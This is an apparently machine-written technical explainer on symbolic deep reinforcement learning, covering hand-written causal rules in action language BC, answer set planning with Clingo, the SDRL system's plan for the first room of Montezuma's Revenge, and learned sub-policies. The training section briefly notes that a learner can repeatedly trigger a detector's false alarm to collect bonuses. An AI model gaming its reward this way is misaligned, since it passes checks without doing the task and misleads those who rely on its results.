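# Symbolic deep reinforcement learning: planning with human-written causal rules and learned skills

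## What symbolic deep reinforcement learning is

Symbolic deep reinforcement learning is a way of building agents (programs that choose actions) for long tasks. A person writes coarse rules describing what each large step of the task changes and when that step is possible. A planning program arranges the steps into a plan, and neural networks learn by trial and error how to carry out each one. The name comes from a system that Lyu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SDRL* (2018) and published at the AAAI conference in 2019. The approach is attractive because a person can read and challenge the plan, although the networks are as opaque as any others.

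Both halves are much older than the combination, and each has a weakness that the other might cover.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment that is always in some *state*. The agent picks an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action for every state (or a probability for each action). Learning means searching for the policy that yields the most reward over time, usually with a discount so that early rewards count for more than late ones. The agent starts without a model of the environment, so it can only find out what an action does, and what reward it brings, by trying it.

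One standard method, Q-learning, estimates for each pair of state and action how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Each new experience moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available in the next state. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. In a small grid world, these estimates fit in a table. A video game whose state is a screen of pixels has too many states for a table, so the *deep Q-network* (DQN) that Mnih and colleagues described in 2015 uses a neural network to approximate the estimates. DQNs have outplayed human experts at Atari games.

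Methods such as DQN do badly at *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the first room, the avatar has to climb down ladders and get past a rotating skull to fetch a key, which earns 100 points, and then go back and open a door, which earns 300. No other step towards the door earns points. According to Lyu and colleagues, the best possible run takes more than 200 primitive actions (single joystick moves), and a plain DQN frequently ends with a score of 0. The difficulty is *sparse reward*. Until a series of random moves happens to reach the key, the agent has no success to learn from.

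An older remedy lets the agent choose among longer stretches of behaviour, called *options*. An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, the option "climb down to the lower right ladder" could start whenever the avatar stands on the middle platform and stop when the avatar reaches the ladder. With good options, the room takes fewer than ten decisions instead of a couple of hundred. But someone has to define the options, and the agent still has to discover a useful order for them.

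### Planning with symbols

Symbolic planning uses knowledge written by a person and needs no experience. The person lists *fluents*, which are named properties of the world whose values can change, such as whether the avatar has the key. A *symbolic state* gives a value to every fluent. The person also writes each action's *preconditions* (what must hold before it) and *effects* (what it changes).

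*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) uses an office robot as an example. The action "get coffee" has no preconditions, and its effect is that the robot has coffee. "Deliver coffee" requires the robot to have coffee. Afterwards, the robot and the coffee are at the office, and the robot no longer has the coffee. Given a starting state in which no fluents hold and the goal that both coffee and mail have been delivered, an off-the-shelf planner can return a *plan*: get coffee, get mail, deliver coffee, deliver mail. Each action is possible when its turn comes, and the last one reaches the goal. To give the robot a different errand, the user changes the goal and keeps the rules.

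The plan is short enough to read because it leaves out the walls, the route and the number of moves, but leaving them out also means it can fail. Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016), in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, attribute the brittleness of plans to the models behind them, which overlook details, misdescribe how things change or rest on false assumptions. They worked with a service robot in a real office building. It often failed when it relied on planning alone, and with only reinforcement learning it often could not finish its tasks in a reasonable time.

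### One pass through the room

SDRL divides the work among a *planner*, a *controller* and a *meta-controller*. For the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the human-written rules refer to six locations (the middle platform, the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder, a spot to the left of the skull, the key and the right door) and whether the avatar holds the key. Separate software, called the *grounding function*, checks whether a symbolic state holds in a screen image. SDRL uses this function to turn each step of a symbolic plan into a *subtask*, an option with human-readable start and end conditions but no policy yet.

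Suppose the planner starts from "on the middle platform, no key". It might propose three subtasks: go to the lower right ladder, cross to the lower left ladder, and go to the key. It has no evidence yet that the key is worth anything. The rules give every untried subtask a very high value by default, so plans with new steps rank higher.

The controller then trains a deep Q-network on each subtask, and the policy learned for a subtask is its *sub-policy*. The network gets its own training signal, the *intrinsic reward*, as soon as the avatar reaches the end of the subtask. This reward can come after a single ladder, for example, whereas a plain DQN gets no reward until the avatar reaches the key. These earlier rewards provide most of the help with sparse reward.

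Next, the meta-controller scores each subtask. If the sub-policy completed the subtask in fewer than 90 per cent of the last 100 attempts, the score is a penalty. Otherwise, the score reflects the reward from the environment. From these scores, the meta-controller learns a value for taking each subtask in each symbolic state.

The planner receives those values as facts alongside the written rules, and must now find a plan with a higher total than the last one. If the old plan stopped at the key, a better one carries the key back up to the middle platform and across to the door. The planner also uses the values to drop steps that the rules permit but the networks cannot carry out. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the rules allowed a direct trip from the lower right ladder to the key, but no sub-policy ever learned it, so the final seven-step plan goes by the lower left ladder instead. The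 cycle repeats until the planner can find no better plan.

A person describes what is possible in the room but doesn't tell the system to open the door. Rewards determine what is worth doing, and the planner's only goal is to find a plan of higher quality than the last. Lyu and colleagues call this an *intrinsic goal*.

### What the person has to supply

Lyu and colleagues explicitly assume that a human expert can fairly easily write down how a domain works at a high level, even if the description is inaccurate. They also assume that progress in computer vision has made it fairly easy to build perception modules that recognise objects and their properties.

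They do argue for the first. Many domains resemble each other when described coarsely enough. For example, a taxi collecting a passenger and an avatar collecting a key both move between places, reach the same place as an object and use it. An expert can therefore carry most of the rules from one problem to the next and add a few. They also argue that precision isn't desirable, because a coarse model leaves the learning part free to cope with change.

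Other work suggests that how easy the rules are to write depends a lot on the domain. Illanes and colleagues point out that rules that match an environment are hard to write, since the author has to foresee what a well-trained policy will do on its way to each subgoal. In their Minecraft-like test world, an agent that carries wood across a tool bench turns it into a plank whether it needs one or not, and the rules did not cover this. Following a fixed plan still gave reasonable results after little training, which is a point in favour of coarse rules, but a more flexible way of following the plan did no better there than ordinary hierarchical learning without a plan. Yamamoto, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning*, raise a different problem. Most planners need a complete list of objects in advance, and in a world whose size and contents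 change every episode, a person may find it too laborious to describe things at a level where such a list exists. (They were proposing a planner without that requirement, so they had a reason to stress it.) The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* has a fixed layout and six named places, so it is about as easy a case as one could choose.

The second assumption has less support. For their grounding function, Lyu and colleagues wrote custom code for this game that locates the avatar, the skull, the ladders and the platforms. Code like this can detect that the avatar has picked up the key by checking whether the boxes around the two overlap. This works, but it shows only that someone can build perception for one room by hand, not that perception is generally available.

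### Where the design came from

By 1998, researchers were already using hand-written structure to constrain a learner. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, published that year, Parr and Russell had a person write a program that left some choices to be learned. They tested it on an agent crossing an obstacle-filled maze of about 3,600 states. The program covered choosing a corridor and following it, but the agent had to learn whether to back away from an obstacle or follow the wall. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that their method reached in 270,000, or about 33 times as many. They remark that the speed-up "reflects the provision of knowledge", a caution that applies to every later system in this line. They also proved that their method converges to the best policy the program allows, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

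In Parr and Russell's method, a person writes the procedure and there is no planner. Ryan and Pendrith's *RL-TOPS* used planning to choose which learned behaviour to run at a given time, and aimed to reuse the behaviours across problems. *Using Abstract Models of Behaviours to Automatically Generate Reinforcement Learning Hierarchies* (Ryan, 2002) derived the whole hierarchy from a symbolic model, so a person could now describe what actions do and leave the procedure to a machine. Illanes and colleagues credit Ryan with being the first to use such a model to define tasks, break them down and guide the learner. According to Leonetti and colleagues, though, Ryan's system considered only the shortest plans and did not allow for errors in the model.

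Leonetti and colleagues' method, DARLING, makes that allowance. The planner produces every plan up to a certain length, which in their experiments was one and a half times the length of the shortest. The method filters out plans with pointless detours and merges the rest into a set of permitted actions for each state. The agent then learns by experience which of these actions brings the most reward. Longer plans are kept because a plan with more steps may work better in practice, or may get a robot out of a dead end. However, the agent explores only the part of the environment that the planner has selected, so it may never discover the best policy. Leonetti and colleagues accept this because, they argue, no learner would find the best policy in acceptable time in the domains they care about.

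In DARLING, the planner does its work before learning starts and replans only when the agent strays outside the states the planner covered. *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) repeatedly feeds what the agent learns about rewards back to the planner, which then looks for a better plan. The paper shows the benefit in a small taxi world, where a delivery earned a larger reward if the taxi had passed through one particular square. The written rules did not include this bonus. A pure planning agent took the shortest route every time and never found it, while PEORL tried longer routes, found the bonus and settled on a plan that included the square.

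Yang and colleagues also distinguish PEORL from Ryan's work by saying that the earlier symbolic actions corresponded one to one with primitive actions. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Leonetti and colleagues, in which Ryan's agent learned an underlying behaviour for each operator. It is safer to say that what was new in PEORL was the feedback from learning to planning.

PEORL stored its values in tables, so it could not work from pixels, and the PEORL paper named deep learning as a next step. SDRL added deep learning, with the grounding function, the deep Q-networks and the meta-controller that evaluates how well those networks perform. It also removed the fixed end state from PEORL's goals, such as the passenger being at the destination, and kept only the requirement to find a better plan. Illanes and colleagues regard this way of generating goals as the main contribution of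 SDRL. In their own setting the user states the goal, so the agent does not have to generate one.

### What "interpretable" covers

Lyu and colleagues claim that SDRL has "task-level interpretability" and is "interpretable by construction". The claim is about the sequence of subtasks. Anyone who knows the six locations can read "from the lower left ladder to the key, without the key" and check it against the rules. The plan is interpretable "by construction" because people wrote the vocabulary and the planner can only combine what is in it, so reading the plan takes no further analysis.

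The interpretability claim does not extend to the sub-policies. Each is a convolutional network that turns pixels into joystick moves, and the plan does not explain why the avatar jumped at one moment and waited at another. This sense of interpretability is narrower than the general definition that Lyu and colleagues quote in the same paper, which is describing a system's internals so that humans can understand them. SDRL does that for the planner but not for the networks.

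They also did not measure how well people understand the plans. They call interpretability a qualitative metric and support it with figures showing which subtasks the system learned and when, which they assume readers will find easy to follow. That is probably true for a seven-step plan in a single room, but it would be a bolder claim for a plan of seventy steps.

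## Writing the causal rules

The builders of a system like SDRL must first write the action description, the full set of causal laws for the domain. Lyu and colleagues wrote theirs in the formal language BC, which Yang and colleagues had already used for PEORL. In *Action Language BC*, Lee, Lifschitz and Yang built it from two older languages, B and C+, because each could express things that were difficult or impossible to express in the other.

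### The kinds of law

The person writing the rules first defines the fluents, each with a finite list of possible values, and the actions. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the fluent `loc` (where the avatar is) has six values: the middle platform (`mp`), the right door (`rd`), the spot to the left of the skull (`ls`), the lower left ladder (`lll`), the lower right ladder (`lrl`) and the key (`key`). The fluent `picked(key)` is either true or false. The only action is `move(L)`, where `L` is any of the six places.

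A *static law* connects fluents at a single moment. Under the law `picked(key)=true if loc=key`, the avatar has the key in every state where it is at the key's location, so the rules don't need a separate "pick up" action.

A *dynamic law* connects one moment with the next. For example, `move(L) causes loc=L` means that an avatar that moves to L is at L afterwards. A dynamic law can also have a condition. Under `a causes A if B`, action `a` causes `A` only if `B` held before the action. Otherwise, the agent can still perform the action, but it won't have that effect.

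A *nonexecutable* law forbids an action under a given condition. For example, `nonexecutable move(key) if picked(key)` stops an avatar that has the key from going to fetch it again. The law is shorthand for two dynamic laws that give the same fluent two different values after the action. Since a fluent can have only one value at a time, no next state exists and the action is impossible.

A *default* law gives a fluent a value that holds unless something else in the description contradicts it. SDRL uses laws of this kind to give untried subtasks a high starting value. An *inertial* law is a default that keeps a fluent's value the same from one time step to the next. With `inertial loc`, for example, the avatar's location stays the same unless something changes it.

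### The frame problem

When the avatar climbs a ladder with the key in its hand, it still has the key at the other end. This doesn't follow from a law about where the avatar ends up. The author could write a separate law for every fluent that each action leaves unchanged, but with 50 actions and 50 fluents, that could take almost 2,500 laws. Researchers call this the *frame problem*. With inertia, a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it, so the author can replace the 2,500 laws with 50, one for each fluent.

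In B, and in the older planning languages STRIPS and ADL, every fluent is inertial. BC makes inertia optional, because some fluents change without any action. Lee and colleagues give the example of a leaking container that holds 10 units and loses 3 at each step. Instead of inertia, they use a default that sets the next amount to the current amount minus 3, but never below zero. If the container starts full and someone refills it at step 3, the solver computes the amounts as 10, 7, 4, 1, 10, 7, 4, 1, 0, 0.

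The drawback is that someone writing rules can forget to ask for inertia, which can't happen in a language that has it built in. The laws that Lyu and colleagues print for the game make the location and the plan quality inertial, but not the key. Read strictly, these laws rule out every move except the one straight to the key. If the avatar moves from the platform to the lower right ladder, for example, no law gives `picked(key)` a value there. BC requires every fluent to have a value, so the move has no next state. The working program must have made the key inertial, perhaps in the declarations of fluents, which the printed version leaves out.

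### From laws to a plan

An action description defines a *transition system*, which is a graph of states connected by arrows. Each state is a symbolic state that the static laws allow, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another under the dynamic laws. The avatar can be at any of six locations, with or without the key, which makes 12 combinations. The static law about the key rules out being at the key without having it, which leaves 11 states. A plan is a path from the starting state to a state that meets the goal.

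For larger domains nobody can draw this map, so the author hands the search to an *answer set solver* such as Clingo. Lee and colleagues define a translation that turns each law into a rule with a time stamp. For the laws above, the core of the result looks like this:

```
loc(L,I+1) :- move(L,I).
{loc(L,I+1)} :- loc(L,I).
picked(true,I) :- loc(key,I).
:- move(key,I), picked(true,I).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `I` is the step number. The first rule describes the effect of moving. The second describes inertia, and its curly brackets allow the solver to include the fact without requiring it. The third is the static law about the key. The fourth is a prohibition because it has nothing to the left of `:-`. Further rules require each fluent to have exactly one value at each step.

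An *answer set* is a collection of facts that satisfies all the rules and contains only facts that the rules support. This is enough to make inertia work. The avatar must have exactly one location at each step. If it stays put, the rules support only its old location for the next step, so the solver must keep it. If it moves, the first rule supplies a new location, so the solver can't keep the old one as well.

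The solver is free to choose which actions happen at each step. Lee and colleagues prove that the answer sets for a given number of steps correspond exactly to the paths of that length in the transition system. To get a plan, the rule writer adds the starting state and the goal as further constraints and runs the solver for one step, then two, and so on. The first answer set found gives a shortest plan.

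Running the solver for zero steps is also a quick way to check the static laws, because the answer sets are then the legal states. Lee and colleagues do this for three stackable blocks and get 13, the number of ways to arrange three blocks in towers on a table. An author who got a different number would know before planning that something was wrong.

### The first room worked through

The printed action description for *Montezuma's Revenge* has nine laws. Five track plan quality, and four describe the room. Those four are not enough to derive a sensible plan, so the table adds four more laws for illustration.

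| Law | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| `move(L) causes loc=L` | After a move to L, the avatar is at L | Printed |
| `inertial loc` | The avatar stays where it is unless it moves | Printed |
| `picked(key)=true if loc=key` | At the key's location, the avatar has the key | Printed |
| `nonexecutable move(key) if picked(key)` | The avatar cannot fetch a key it already has | Printed |
| `inertial picked(key)` | The avatar keeps the key | Illustrative |
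| `nonexecutable move(L) if loc=L1`, for every L1 and L without a link from L1 to L | The avatar can only follow links | Illustrative |
| `open=true if loc=rd, picked(key)=true` | The door opens when the avatar reaches it with the key | Illustrative |
| `inertial open` | The door stays as it is unless something changes it | Illustrative |

The law about links needs a list. The ten subtasks that Lyu and colleagues' networks managed to learn imply nine one-way links: `mp` to `lrl` and back, `lrl` to `lll` and back, `lll` to `key` and back, `lrl` to `ls`, `ls` to `key`, and `mp` to `rd`. The avatar starts on the middle platform without the key, and the door is closed. The goal is `open=true`. (SDRL itself works without such a goal.)

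The plan is easiest to find by working backwards. Inertia keeps the door closed until the avatar is at the door with the key. The avatar can reach the door only from the middle platform, so its last move must be from `mp` to `rd`, and it must already have the key. It can get the key only at `key`, so the plan has to go from the platform to the key, back to the platform, and on to the door.

Reaching the key takes three moves: to the lower right ladder, then to either the lower left ladder or the spot left of the skull, then to the key. Returning also takes three, because the only link out of `key` leads to the lower left ladder. The final move to the door brings the total to seven, so Clingo would find no answer set for any length from one to six.

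| Step | Action | Has the key afterwards? | Door afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `move(lrl)` | No | Closed |
| 2 | `move(lll)` | No | Closed |
| 3 | `move(key)` | Yes, by the static law | Closed |
| 4 | `move(lll)` | Yes, by inertia | Closed |
| 5 | `move(lrl)` | Yes, by inertia | Closed |
| 6 | `move(mp)` | Yes, by inertia | Closed |
| 7 | `move(rd)` | Yes, by inertia | Open, by the static law |

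SDRL settled on this plan. A second plan of seven steps passes to the left of the skull at step 2, and the laws favour neither plan. In the experiment, the network for that step reached a success rate of 90 per cent and then fell back to zero, so the route by the ladder was the one that remained.

The list of links and the training results rule out two short plans that the printed laws allow. With the four printed laws and inertia for the key, but no links, the avatar could collect the key and reach the door in two moves, because it could go anywhere in one step. The list of links rules out this plan. With links for all 13 subtasks that Lyu and colleagues list, including the three that no network learned, the shortest plan has four moves: `lrl`, `key`, `lrl`, `rd`. The training results rule out this second plan.

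The printed laws also allow the avatar to walk to the door without the key. This apparent omission is harmless. A network learned that subtask too, but the subtask earned no reward, so the planner dropped it. A rule writer can leave out a precondition if the planner can learn from the rewards that it is needed, though the system will then train a step that turns out to be useless.

### BC or PDDL

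Most planning research uses a different language, PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL author writes each action with its preconditions and effects, and everything the effects don't mention stays the same. The room would need only one action, `move`, which takes the avatar from one place to another. Its preconditions would be that the avatar is at the first place and that a link leads to the second. Its effects would be that the avatar is at the second place and, if that place is `key`, that it has the key. Lyu and colleagues remark that they could have used PDDL just as easily, which seems right for a domain this small.

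BC works better when one change causes others. If the avatar could reach the key by walking, jumping or falling, the static law about the key would cover all three, whereas direct effects would require the author to repeat the consequence under each action. Lee and colleagues criticise STRIPS and ADL, the forerunners of PDDL, for lacking such indirect effects. They also value recursive definitions, such as "a block is in a tower if it rests on the table or on a block that is in a tower". Later versions of PDDL allow recursive definitions too, through *derived predicates*, but the planner recomputes these in every state, so a derived "has the key" would become false as soon as the avatar left the key's location.

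BC can also describe processes that run by themselves, like the leak, which classical PDDL can't do without extensions. PEORL and SDRL both need plans whose total value is above some number, and an answer set solver makes it easy to add that requirement. PEORL used Clingcon, a relative of Clingo that handles linear arithmetic more efficiently.

PDDL has many mature planners, such as Fast Downward, and requires an author to remember fewer things. Answer set planning also takes more computation as plans get longer, because the solver needs a copy of every rule for every step. This hardly matters for a seven-step plan, but PDDL would probably be the safer choice for a plan of several hundred steps.

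### A door that opens from the wrong side

Even a short action description can contain a mistake that is hard to see on the page. In the preprint of PEORL, Yang and colleagues describe a 20 × 20 grid in which an agent has to reach the cell (9,10). The only way in is from (9,9), through a door that the agent must first activate and then push open. Two of the printed laws are:

```
activate causes dooractive if pos(9,9), ~dooractive
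push causes dooropen if pos(9,10), dooractive
```

The tilde means "not". Another law forbids moving east from (9,9) while the door is closed. The printed plan starts at (9,8) and has four steps: move east, activate, push, move east. The agent therefore pushes from (9,9), but under the law for `push`, the door opens only if the agent is at (9,10), on the far side.

The plan fails because its third step doesn't open the door. The agent reaches (9,9) and activates the door. No law forbids pushing there, so the agent can take the third step, but the condition on the effect isn't met and inertia keeps the door closed. The fourth step is then impossible. Given these laws and the four fixed actions, Clingo would return no answer set.

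If the author let Clingo search for its own plan, the result would depend on the walls. When the door is the only entrance to (9,10), no plan of any length exists, because the agent can't get in without opening the door, which it can only do from inside. But Yang and colleagues print only a sample of their laws, and none of the printed laws wall off the cell. With just these laws and matching ones for the other directions, the shortest plan has six steps: east, activate, north, east, south, push. The agent walks around the door and opens it from inside, which satisfies the stated goal.

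From either result, an author could see that something is wrong, but not which line is at fault. Changing (9,10) to (9,9) in the law for `push` restores the four-step plan in both cases. The mistake is probably only in the printed text, since Yang and colleagues report that their agent reliably opened the door. A solver can expose this kind of mistake in seconds, but some wrong laws produce a sensible plan that fails only in the real environment, after the agent has been trained.

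### How coarse the laws should be

The author also has to decide how much detail to include. PEORL's grid world has a separate position value for each of 400 cells, but its description of the door is coarse. The action `push` doesn't specify a force, although the agent can choose one from 0 to 60 and only values from 20 up to (but not including) 40 work. Likewise, `activate` stands for grabbing the doorknob with the right force and turning it clockwise. The laws also leave out the bumpers, which carry a penalty of 15 or 30 points each. Roughly, the author describes what is possible, and the agent learns how to do it and what penalties it brings.

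Larger steps make for shorter plans, but a network may not be able to learn them, and this limited how coarse the rules could be in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Three subtasks skipped an intermediate stop, and all three failed in training: from the lower right ladder to the key, from the key back to that ladder, and from that ladder straight to the door. If the rules had left out the lower left ladder and training had gone the same way, the avatar would have had no reliable route to the key and no way back.

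An author probably could not have known this by looking at the screen. Lyu and colleagues listed more subtasks than they needed and used the training results to eliminate some. Six of the 13 were not in the final plan. This is a sensible hedge, but every extra candidate adds training time, and a building with 60 named places would have far more candidates.

The systems cope well with laws that omit things, such as the bumpers or the force on the door. The law with the misplaced push is as coarse as the laws around it, but its one wrong coordinate is enough to leave the agent without a plan. Lyu and colleagues' view that an accurate model is "neither necessary nor useful" therefore needs some qualification.

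### How much work it is

The expert's printed contribution to the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiment is small. It consists of six locations, one property besides location, and nine laws, but it is not the whole contribution. The laws permit 50 moves between locations, counting moves with and without the key separately, and the 13 subtasks cover only 16 of these. (Counted the same way, the subtasks cover 18 moves, but two of those send the avatar to fetch a key it already has, which the printed laws forbid.) So somebody ruled out about two-thirds of the moves that the laws allow.

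Lyu (2019), in *Knowledge-Based Sequential Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, describes all 13 subtasks as pre-defined, although Lyu and colleagues write that symbolic transitions are "automatically mapped to subtasks", which might suggest that the subtasks were derived from the causal laws. A full count of what humans supplied should therefore include 12 one-way links between places, the hand-written grounding function, and the intrinsic reward, which Lyu and colleagues call a "pseudo-reward crafted by the human" on their conference poster.

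They argue that the work is still light, for two reasons. The first is that domains resemble each other, so an author can reuse general-purpose *action modules*, ready-made groups of laws for things like movement. The published examples give this some support. The law for moving a block in Lee and colleagues' block world is `Move(B,L) causes Loc(B)=L`, which is practically the same as the law for moving the avatar, and PEORL's grid world has a similar one. But the conditions that block a move don't carry over. A block can't move if another block is on top of it, the agent in the grid can't walk off the edge, and the avatar needs a link. An author has to work out these conditions again for each domain, and they contain most of what is specific to that domain.

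The other part is *elaboration tolerance*, which means that an author can add new information without changing much of what is already there. How far this holds depends on the addition. To put a trapdoor over the lower left ladder, the author adds a fluent, makes it inertial, and writes one nonexecutable law. To open a new passage, the author adds one link to the list. If the author had instead written a separate prohibition for each of the 21 pairs of places without a link, opening a passage would mean finding and deleting an old law.

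Exceptions to effects are harder to write. Suppose one ladder is slippery, and an avatar trying to reach it sometimes lands somewhere else. The law `move(L) causes loc=L` doesn't allow exceptions, so the rule writer has to rewrite it. Unlike BC, C+ can express effects that a later law cancels. The laws for plan quality have a similar problem. Apart from inertia, Lyu and colleagues print four of these laws, some for an avatar with the key and the rest for an avatar without it. A second object to carry, such as a torch, would double them to eight. A short script could generate the extra laws, so this is only an inconvenience.

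Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues report how long the laws took to write or how many drafts they needed. The evidence that the work is light consists of a few small domains and the resemblance between them. It also matters who did the writing. Fangkai Yang is an author of both papers and one of the three designers of BC, so these descriptions come from a team with about as much expertise in the language as anyone could have. A better test would time people who had never seen the language or the room, and count their mistakes. (Some researchers would rather pass on part of the job: Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, use a language model to interpret the problem and supply common-sense knowledge, and leave the reasoning to an action language.)

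The published laws suggest that a description's length is a poor measure of the effort needed to write it. PEORL's excerpt contains the misplaced push. SDRL's nine laws don't make the key inertial, and they use two names, `cost` and `quality`, for what should be the same running total. They also compute that total as `L+Z`, where L is a location, although the formula in the body of the paper correctly adds Z to the previous total. These look like printing errors, and running a solver once would have exposed most of them. But experts made them in descriptions that fit on a fraction of a page, so an estimate of the work should include running the planner and tracking down any errors that appear.

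## Training a policy for each step of the plan

Suppose the solver returns a plan whose third step takes the avatar from the lower left ladder to the key. Before a network can practise this step, the system must detect from the screen where the step begins and when it ends. SDRL uses the grounding function for both.

### From two symbolic states to an option

Lyu and colleagues write this function as F(s, s̃), where s is a symbolic state and s̃ is a screen image. It returns true only if every fluent has the same value in the image as in s.

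The step to the key has the start state `loc=lll, picked(key)=false` and the end state `loc=key, picked(key)=true`. The matching option may start from any image for which F returns true for the start state, and it stops at the first image for which F returns true for the end state. The system has to learn only the policy that gets from one to the other.

This definition gives the option only one way to stop. If the avatar goes to the other ladder instead, the option keeps running until it reaches a limit on the number of moves. Strictly, the definition also makes "lower left ladder to lower right ladder" two options, one with the key and one without, because a symbolic state covers every fluent. Lyu and colleagues merge such pairs in five of their 13 subtasks, which is sensible because the route is the same with or without the key.

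SDRL's controller follows the design of Kulkarni and colleagues' earlier hierarchical DQN, which tied each subtask to an object on the screen. SDRL instead defines each subtask by a pair of states, which also fixes where the attempt begins, so the network doesn't have to learn to reach the object from everywhere. Lyu and colleagues think this made their subtasks easier to learn.

### Detecting the fluents

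SDRL's hand-written check for the key tests whether the avatar's box overlaps the key's box, which works only at the moment of contact. The avatar still has the key after it moves away, so F needs another cue, such as the key's absence from its usual spot. Lyu and colleagues don't describe the cue they used.

In a robot simulator, a detector can read positions directly, but somebody still has to choose the cut-offs. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Based on Planning Operators* (Zhang, Dean and Ramirez-Amaro, 2023) uses block-stacking experiments in which a block counts as lifted when it is more than 0.01 metres up. A block counts as graspable when it is between the gripper's fingers and less than 0.01 metres from the gripper. Such rules are easy to check, but a bonus given at 0.01 metres does not train the policy to lift the block any higher.

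Some conditions have no obvious formula. Liu, de Winter and colleagues (*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning-Based Skill Insertions for Task and Motion Planning*, 2024) trained a robot arm to use a bar to drag a cup back within reach, which works only from some positions. They ran the trained policy from random positions towards random goals, labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and trained a classifier on the labels. The planner uses the classifier's output as a precondition called `CanRetrieveFrom`. Nobody has to label images by hand, but the classifier is specific to that policy and would need retraining if the policy changed.

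More recent work uses vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) prompts such a model with the name of a *predicate* (a fluent that is either true or false) and the objects it applies to, for example to check that nothing is on the coffee table. The model outputs "true", "false" or "unknown", and "unknown" counts as false. After the first step, the prompt also includes the previous image, its labels and the last action. This comes closer to the generally available perception that Lyu and colleagues assumed in 2018, but the error rates are still a problem.

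*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how much those errors matter. Vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about the preconditions and effects of each action, and a standard planner used the answers. For comparison, the same models chose actions directly. In a world of coloured blocks, the planner solved 46 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 9 per cent for direct choice. In a simulated household, the planner solved 5 per cent and direct choice solved 34 per cent.

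Stronger models judged almost perfectly whether one block was on another, but even the strongest scored below 90 per cent on the household questions of whether things were open, reachable or next to each other. Merler and colleagues had checked that a planner with access to the true state could solve every household task, and their simulator carried out actions without any learned control. Wrong answers about the scene are therefore the most likely cause of most of the failures.

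An episode could require up to 120 answers. If errors were independent, a model that was right 99 per cent of the time would answer all 120 correctly in about 30 per cent of episodes. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would do so in about three episodes in a million. These figures overstate how often mistakes would make an episode fail, because the system can recover from some of them by checking the scene again and replanning. The models are no longer the newest, although GPT-5.2 did little better than the older GPT-4.1.

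*SkillWrapper* (2025) reports a similar gap in robot experiments. The model evaluated individual predicates correctly far more often than the planner succeeded, partly because a single wrong value can make planning fail.

Training requires an even more accurate detector, because the system checks for the end state after every move. If the detector gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of images, an attempt lasting 30 moves has a 26 per cent chance of stopping too early, again assuming independent errors. In practice, a detector tends to make the same mistake on similar images. This can be worse, because the learner earns a bonus whenever it triggers the mistake and so learns to trigger it again.

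Querying a vision-language model throughout training would also be slow. SDRL needed about 1.5 million samples to learn the first room, and at one second per query, asking the model about each of them would take more than 17 days. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) avoids this by having the model label a stored set of images and training a smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier then does the checking during training.

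They also treat each label as evidence that could be wrong. For every predicate, they estimate how often the labeller reports it when it is true and when it is false. The system uses these rates to keep a probability for each stage the task might have reached. Suppose, for illustration, that the avatar is at the key in 1 per cent of images, and the labeller reports this in 95 per cent of those images and in 2 per cent of the others. After one positive label, the chance that the avatar is at the key is about 32 per cent.

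Causal knowledge also helps here. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a mistaken "drawer open" label can't complete the task while the drawer is still locked. In all three test domains, Parac and Ardon's method succeeded more often than other ways of getting rewards from a vision-language model. But they needed some correct labels to estimate the error rates. SDRL's planner also takes one definite starting state, so it couldn't use these probabilities without changes.

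### What happens in one training attempt

The agent makes a joystick move, usually the one to which the subtask's network assigns the highest value. The game produces the next image, F checks whether the image shows the end state, and the controller calculates the intrinsic reward.

That reward is a fixed bonus if the avatar has reached the end state, and otherwise whatever reward the environment gives. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus is 1 and losing a life costs 1. Lyu and colleagues describe the bonus as "a large number", and 1 is large here only because no other move earns anything. The 100 points for the key don't enter this signal, so fetching the key is worth as much to the controller as climbing down a ladder. (The points count later, in the *extrinsic reward*, which is the meta-controller's score for the subtask.)

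*SAGE* (Chester, Dann and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system with a planner between two learners. This system adds the completion bonus to the environment's reward instead of replacing that reward, so a large penalty for the final move still counts against the policy.

The controller stores each move as a record of the image, action, reward and next image. Each subtask has its own *replay memory* of these records, and the network trains on samples from it. This lets the network learn from the same move several times. The samples also mix old moves with new ones, so the network doesn't train only on a run of nearly identical frames. SDRL samples records more often if the network predicted them badly.

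For each sampled record, training reduces the gap between the network's current estimate and a target:

```
target = r_i + γ · max Q(s', a')
loss   = average of (target − Q(s, a))²
```

Here `r_i` is the intrinsic reward, `s` and `s'` are the images before and after the move, `γ` is the discount, and the maximum is over the possible next actions `a'`. When the move completes the subtask, nothing follows it, so the target is just the bonus. In the published formula, the reward is `r_e`, the symbol for the extrinsic reward. This must be a slip. Lyu and colleagues write that the controller learns from intrinsic rewards, and the system works out the extrinsic reward only after an attempt has ended, whereas the loss needs a number for every move. (They also print `s` where the target needs `s'`.)

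Because the target uses the maximum estimated value, it tends to be too high. Suppose three actions are all truly worth 0, but the network's estimates are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The maximum is 0.3, and this error spreads to earlier moves. SDRL therefore uses *double Q-learning*, in which one set of estimates picks the action and another supplies its value. The second set is unlikely to overrate the same action by the same amount.

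After each attempt at a subtask, the system updates the subtask's *success ratio*, the share of the last 100 episodes in which the sub-policy completed the subtask. While this ratio is below 0.9, the meta-controller receives a penalty for choosing that subtask.

### How reliable each step has to be

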